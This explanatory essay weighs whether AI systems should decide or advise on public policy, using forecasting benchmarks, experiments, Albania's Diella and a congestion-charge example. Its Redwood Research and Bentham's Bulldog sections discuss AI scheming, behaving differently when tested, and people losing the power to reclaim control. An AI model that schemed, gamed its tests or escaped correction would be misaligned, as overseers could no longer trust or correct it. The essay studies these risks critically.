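In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. He was alarmed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists wanted to treat patients with such programs. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, whether or not computers can do them. His reason was that a computer calculates, while a human judge or therapist also draws on having lived a human life. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he thought nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom.

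The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar line in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what machines do "reckoning", and thought they might do it far better than people. Judgement, in his sense, also requires a commitment to the world the calculations describe. Someone who judges cares whether a belief is true and takes responsibility for acting on it. A traffic model may predict that a bridge will be clear at noon, but it doesn't care whether an ambulance gets stuck there. Smith also worried that people would get used to reckoning and expect less judgement of one another.

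Current AI systems often give balanced answers to hard questions, which weakens this position if that is what judgement means. Smith's version is harder to test, since two advisers could give the same answer when only one of them cares about it. Weizenbaum's moral claim, like the argument from authority, doesn't depend on the quality of the answers.

The position is weakest when a person would clearly decide worse than an AI. People who have lived full human lives have also made cruel and careless policies, so anyone who holds this view has to explain why those affected should be harmed by a worse decision.

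### Letting AI advise while nobody can verify its values

Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access Claude models, gives a more temporary reason for leaving people in charge. During the current phase of AI development, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight when its aims conflict, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The constitution is about overseeing AI, not who should set transport policy, but the reason applies there too. If nobody can tell whether a system's values are good, people need to be able to reject its advice.

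An invented example shows how much this depends on people's ability to recognise bad advice.

| | AI system's values are good | AI system's values are bad |
|---|---|---|
| AI system decides | 10 | −100 |
| AI system advises, and people reject most bad advice | 8 | −10 |
| AI system advises, and people approve everything | 8 | −100 |

If people reject most bad advice, the city should be more than about 98 per cent sure that the system's values are good before letting it decide. If people approve everything, keeping them in charge only adds delay. The evidence on automation bias is therefore a problem for this position as well as for rules that require human review.

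Verifying that an AI system is honest and obedient would not settle whether it should make open-ended policy decisions. A mayor may trust a civil servant completely and still not want her to be mayor, because she would take the city in a different direction. Anyone who thinks humans should keep making these decisions for now should also say what evidence would change that, or the arrangement may become permanent.

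### Handing decisions to wiser AI

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues for giving AI most high-stakes decisions. The essay is a guest post by a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation, and doesn't represent Forethought's views. It gives three reasons to expect better decisions from AI: developers can train AI to be more virtuous than evolution made people, AI will be more intelligent, and it will decide faster when technology is changing quickly.

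The essay favours AI that reflects on moral questions and changes its values for good reasons. Every past society made serious moral errors, so locking in today's values would probably preserve some of ours. The author guesses that, if there are moral truths, a future in which nobody aims at the right values would have less than 1 per cent of the value of the best one. The argument relies heavily on this guess, which nobody can check.

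Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- There is strong evidence that the AI systems have no hidden aims.
- They are good at moral philosophy and care about getting it right.
- They are willing to change their values in response to new evidence.
- Their preferences are otherwise stable and consistent.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they receive, which for most decisions means far more intelligent than people.
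- They have already made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company.

The second and last conditions are hard to test. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI is better at philosophy than the best people, but philosophers disagree about the answers to philosophical questions, so they can judge the quality of an argument more easily than the truth of its conclusion. A company's accounts show its profit each year, so running a company is a poor test of how well AI would make decisions without such feedback.

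One objection is that people would lose their say. The author replies that citizens already hand power to representatives, and that digital minds may one day far outnumber people, who might ignore their interests. But voters can remove a representative, and they might not be able to take power back from AI systems that controlled the law. The author also proposes a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and AI decides what happens further away, so a council would still decide on its own congestion charge.

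### Deferring because oversight stops working

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* reaches a similar conclusion from the more pessimistic premise that, as AI systems become more capable, organisations that check every decision will fall behind those that don't, and eventually people won't be able to control the systems at all. The post therefore considers how to let AI do nearly all the work of managing the risks from AI, including making strategic decisions and developing its successors. It calls doing this in a hurry hugely risky and says more time for safety work would be much better.

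For a handover to AI to go well, the systems must not be scheming, meaning secretly working towards aims of their own. They must also do good work on open-ended tasks that people can't check, make sensible decisions with little feedback, and continue to accept correction from some group of people. The author would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee.

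The first systems needn't be perfect if they are good enough to make their successors more trustworthy. The author is fairly confident that something like this self-improving process is possible, but unsure how it works or how hard it is to start. Given a good start and about a month's lead over outside risks, the author puts the chance of success at probably above 90 per cent, though this is a personal estimate for a situation that has never occurred.

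The plan relies heavily on testing how AI systems behave, and at least some of those tests must show that good behaviour carries over to work nobody can check. The tests would be misleading if the systems were scheming, or if they behaved differently because they could tell they were being tested. The post mostly assumes that researchers will solve these problems separately.

Redwood Research's proposal is also narrower than a general handover of policy, since people would keep long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. Redwood also considers deferring to AI on some tasks while people keep others, and expects this to matter well before any full handover. A council does something close to this when it lets a program set a price but keeps the vote.

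### Forecasting at the level of the best people

Handing over policy would be easier to defend if AI could predict events as well as the best human forecasters. A public test called ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. It builds on the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the probability a forecaster gives an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

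In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41 per cent of the time. The figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 14 and 16 per cent. These results do not establish that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because the comparison could have missed a real difference.

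Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, which suit machines. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. Cassi AI's system scored above the superforecasters' median forecast on these too, the first AI system to do so.

#### A human baseline from 2024

The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answering new questions. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare scores on different questions, and it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone, although research shows they do better in teams, and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection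 is fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

#### Forecasters who saw the price

Forecasters also saw each market question's current price on the platform, which is already a good estimate of the probability. Good Judgment points out that an older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line* (August 2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by copying the price. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

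| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50 per cent | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests. The test slightly disadvantaged the forecasters, because it used market prices ten days newer than those they saw. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market.

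The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so the prices don't explain why the models scored about the same. But the scores are a poor measure of how well either group forecasts without them. A council that wants to know how a charge would change its centre over ten years usually has no market price to start from. Without one, ForecastBench's own models did hardly better than a coin toss, though they also lacked the tools and extra processing that the leading systems use.

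Despite these objections, the result is good evidence that AI forecasts belong in policy work, at least for short-term questions with clear answers. A council that ignored such forecasts would probably miss useful information.

### Why a good forecast doesn't choose a policy

A forecast of what will happen if a government adopts a policy is different from an estimate of the policy's effect. Suppose a central bank cuts interest rates sharply only in recessions. In those years unemployment is 8 per cent, though it would have been 9 per cent without the cut. In other years unemployment is 5 per cent. An accurate forecaster will predict 8 per cent unemployment if the bank cuts rates sharply and 5 per cent if it doesn't. Someone who took the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of the cut would conclude that it raises unemployment by 3 percentage points, when it actually lowers unemployment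 by 1.

Policy forecasts also have the selective labels problem. If a council asks for forecasts of traffic with and without a charge and then introduces the charge, it can score only the forecast that assumed the charge.

Somebody also has to choose what to forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the benchmark uses only yes-or-no questions and doesn't test the ability to decide which questions are worth asking. In Good Judgment's own trials, AI systems wrote questions that nobody could clearly resolve or that relied on data that didn't exist. Newer systems may do this better, but a forecast of whether traffic will fall by 20 per cent still won't show how a policy affects night workers unless somebody thinks to ask about them too.

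Even with a perfect forecast of every effect, the council would have to decide how many lost trips to accept for each hour saved, and that rate can determine whether the charge is worthwhile.

### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

AI has advanced fastest where programs can check the answers, as in mathematics. Whether policy advice should improve too depends on how much training on checkable tasks helps with open-ended ones. Yin, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) by training copies of one small language model. They varied the practice questions and what the model was rewarded for, but kept the training method and the number of questions (5,000) the same.

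Some copies received a reward when a program matched their final answer to the known correct one. Others received a score from a reward model trained on human preferences, without access to the correct answer. The researchers then tested every copy on mathematics problems and open-ended requests. An AI judge compared each copy's responses to the open-ended requests with those of a reference model.

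| Practice questions | Source of reward | Mathematics problems solved | Open-ended answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects | Answer check | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

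Training on conversation improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics also made the model much better at conversation, but still far worse than the copy trained on conversation. Changing only the reward helped little when the questions were mathematical and more when they covered many subjects. The model needed both open-ended questions and a reward for more than a correct final answer.

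The pattern also held for a model with twice as many parameters. A second AI judge gave lower scores but still scored the copy trained on conversation higher, at 21.9 per cent against 8.9 per cent for the copy trained on mathematics with an answer check. However, both models were tiny compared with those a government would consult. They also answered in a single turn without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to systems that work on a problem for hours.

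For policy, a greater limitation is how the experiment by Yin and colleagues measured success. One AI system rewarded answers that people tend to prefer, and another judged which answers were preferable. A city that did the same with policy advice could get plans that readers like without learning whether those plans work. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that a system that proves theorems must also advise well, but it can't show that training on open-ended answers produces good policy.

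### Experiments with policy advice

Researchers have also tested models more directly on policy advice and similar judgements. Most of these experiments measure whether models agree with experts or change their answers when the wording changes.

#### Agreement with experts

*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared human researchers' recommendations on social security in China with those of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. It rated DeepSeek-R1 as more innovative than the researchers because its proposals coordinated several departments and included numerical targets and a timetable. It also suggested that a model's regional training data affects how well its advice suits a country.

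The study acknowledges that its method can't measure how much better or worse the models are than people. A detailed timetable is also weak evidence that a proposal is good. A language model can add targets and phases to any proposal in seconds, and a human researcher may leave them out because nobody yet knows which targets are realistic.

*Street-Level AI* (2025) tested decisions about individuals, in which officials can at least compare cases. Language models ranked homeless people by their priority for housing services. Without explicit information about risk, the models were inconsistent, and their rankings had almost no correlation with official scores, or even a negative one. The models were also poor at predicting who had actually received help.

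Disagreement with an official score doesn't prove that a model is wrong, because the score is only a proxy for need, and the officials' decisions may have been poor. But if a model ranks the same person high in one run and low in the next, at least one of those rankings is wrong by any standard. The models tested are now more than a year old, so a city should repeat the test with current models before it rules them out or relies on them.

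#### Stability under rewording

Advice should not change when a question is reworded without adding new information. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate their support for political posts from 1 to 5 while answering as an average social media user. When the researchers reworded the question and reversed the scale, ratings changed by an average of 1.05 points, after correcting for the reversal. That is a large change, since two ratings picked at random would differ by an average of 1.6 points. For news items, the average change was 0.81 points.

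This test used role play about posts, not policy advice, and changed the wording and the scale at the same time. The models may have misapplied the reversed scale rather than expressed different opinions. Even so, a council that asks a model to rate ten schemes should ask again with the scale reversed before it trusts the ranking.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) studies a task closer to policy-making. AI agents represented people with different backgrounds in simulated deliberations on six policy topics, and another model wrote the resulting policy. In one experiment, the researchers ran 6,000 deliberations and randomly varied features such as the agents' instructions and speaking order. Five prompt and structural factors affected the policy in the main experiment, and all five did so again when every agent ran on a Google Gemini model.

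Influence varied by only 1.28 percentage points across the five Gemini models. The gap was wider in the main experiment, which used models from different companies. With 6,000 deliberations, researchers can detect effects too small to matter in practice, so statistical significance alone doesn't show that speaking order would reverse a decision. But an organiser who chooses the instructions and the speaking order has some influence over the result, even if every agent represents its person faithfully.

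Some changes of answer are reasonable. In an example from *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a model discussing the role of experts in policy gives a balanced answer to a neutral question, argues for one side when the question invites a personal view, and disagrees openly when the question invites disagreement. A good speechwriter would do the same. In Payne's simulated crises, deadlines made one model much more aggressive, but this result is hard to interpret because the deadlines changed the situation as well as the wording.

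A council could tell these cases apart by writing two sets of questions about a charge. One set would vary only details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and the other would vary facts that should, such as whether night buses run. A useful adviser's answers would stay the same across the first set and change across the second. Steady answers aren't necessarily good ones, since a system can repeat the same mistake however the question is worded.

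### What Albania's AI minister decides

In September 2025 Albania's government gave a ministerial post to Diella, an AI system that had begun as a chatbot for public services. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* explains that Diella's job is public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, and doesn't include proposing policy, despite the ministerial title.

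There is little sign that Diella decides even that yet. According to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a page from the government's Media and Information Agency, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new procurement system as ready to begin while Diella was still being prepared for it. Diella is supposed to supply information about businesses from more than 40 public registers and oversee the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. The same page says technology will support each step, but people will still make the decisions.

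The planned start date for AI in procurement is unclear. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* gives the economy minister's target as autumn of the following year. The headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, from October 2026, puts the start within the autumn.

Evaluating bids can be fairly well-defined only after somebody has chosen the criteria. Suppose one firm offers to repair a road for $8 million and scores 60 out of 100 for quality, while another asks $10 million and scores 90. The cheaper bid gets 100 points for price and the other gets 80. If price counts for 70 per cent, the cheaper firm wins by 88 points to 83. If price and quality count equally, the other firm wins by 85 to 80. Even if a program adds up the points impartially, whoever sets the weights or writes the specification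 can still favour a friend.

The government promoted Diella as a way to fight corruption, so it matters who builds and controls the system. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the investigation was continuing a year after the appointment. The accusations don't show that anyone manipulated Diella, but they do show why the people behind the software still need supervision when it replaces officials.

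### A practical middle course

A government can use AI in policy without first settling the dispute about judgement and wisdom. It can hand the well-defined parts of a decision to AI, use AI to widen the debate about the rest, and try policies on a small scale before committing to them.

#### Handing over the well-defined parts

*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) found that policymakers in Los Angeles were open to AI tools that help officials match homeless people to housing. An AI system could check whether applicants qualify and predict how each would fare with and without a home, but these predictions don't determine who should be housed first.

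Suppose a city must choose which of two homeless people to help first. Help would lower one person's chance of still being homeless in a year from 80 to 60 per cent, and the other's from 50 to 10 per cent. The city would choose the former if it gave priority to the person in greatest danger, and the latter if it gave priority to the person who would benefit most. More accurate predictions would make the choice clearer, but people would still have to decide which priority to follow.

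#### Rival options and dated predictions

Because a language model can argue for almost any position on request, a council can ask it for several plans with different aims. One might save drivers the most time, another might protect low-paid workers, and a third might cut traffic without charging drivers. With several plans to compare, the council is less likely to adopt the aims of one draft without noticing. But it has more to read, and it can't assume the plans are equally good because the model makes a persuasive case for each.

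Each plan should come with dated predictions that somebody can score, such as "There is a 70 per cent chance that fewer than 80,000 cars will enter each weekday in March". "Traffic will improve" is too vague. For comparison, the council should also score a simple rule, such as assuming that next March will be like last March. Dominus recommends this for any test in which forecasters start with a good estimate, since they may score well just by repeating it.

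It takes a long time to tell a good adviser from a poor one by their scores. Suppose one adviser gives a 70 per cent chance to events that happen 70 per cent of the time, while another always answers 50 per cent. The first adviser's Brier score is better by 0.04 on average, but the difference varies from one prediction to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. It takes about 84 independent predictions for the average difference to reach two standard errors. Predictions about a single plan tend to succeed or fail together, so more would be needed to compare advisers on one plan.

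Even a long record of predictions wouldn't show whether the council had chosen the right things to predict. If every plan's predictions were about bus speeds, even the best forecaster's predictions might not help the council judge whether the centre had become a better place to live.

#### Small, reversible trials

A trial can supply part of the comparison that policy decisions usually lack. A city could charge drivers on ten randomly chosen weekdays and not on ten others. Suppose the number of cars a day normally has a standard deviation of 5,000, and the charge reduces it by 10,000. The difference would be about 4.5 standard errors, so the city could be confident of a short-term effect within a month. An AI system could design the schedule, monitor traffic and warn officials if ambulances began to run late.

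Drivers may respond differently to a permanent charge. Over several years some will change jobs, move house or sell a car, which nobody would do over a charge on ten scattered days. A longer trial shows more of these effects but is harder to undo. Some policies, such as demolishing a district, can't be tested in a reversible trial.

Stockholm ran its congestion charge as a trial for about seven months in 2006, and traffic into and out of the charging zone fell by about a fifth. City residents then voted narrowly to keep the charge, while most voters in the neighbouring municipalities that held their own referendums opposed it. Both groups had the same facts about traffic from the trial, but those facts couldn't determine whose votes should count.
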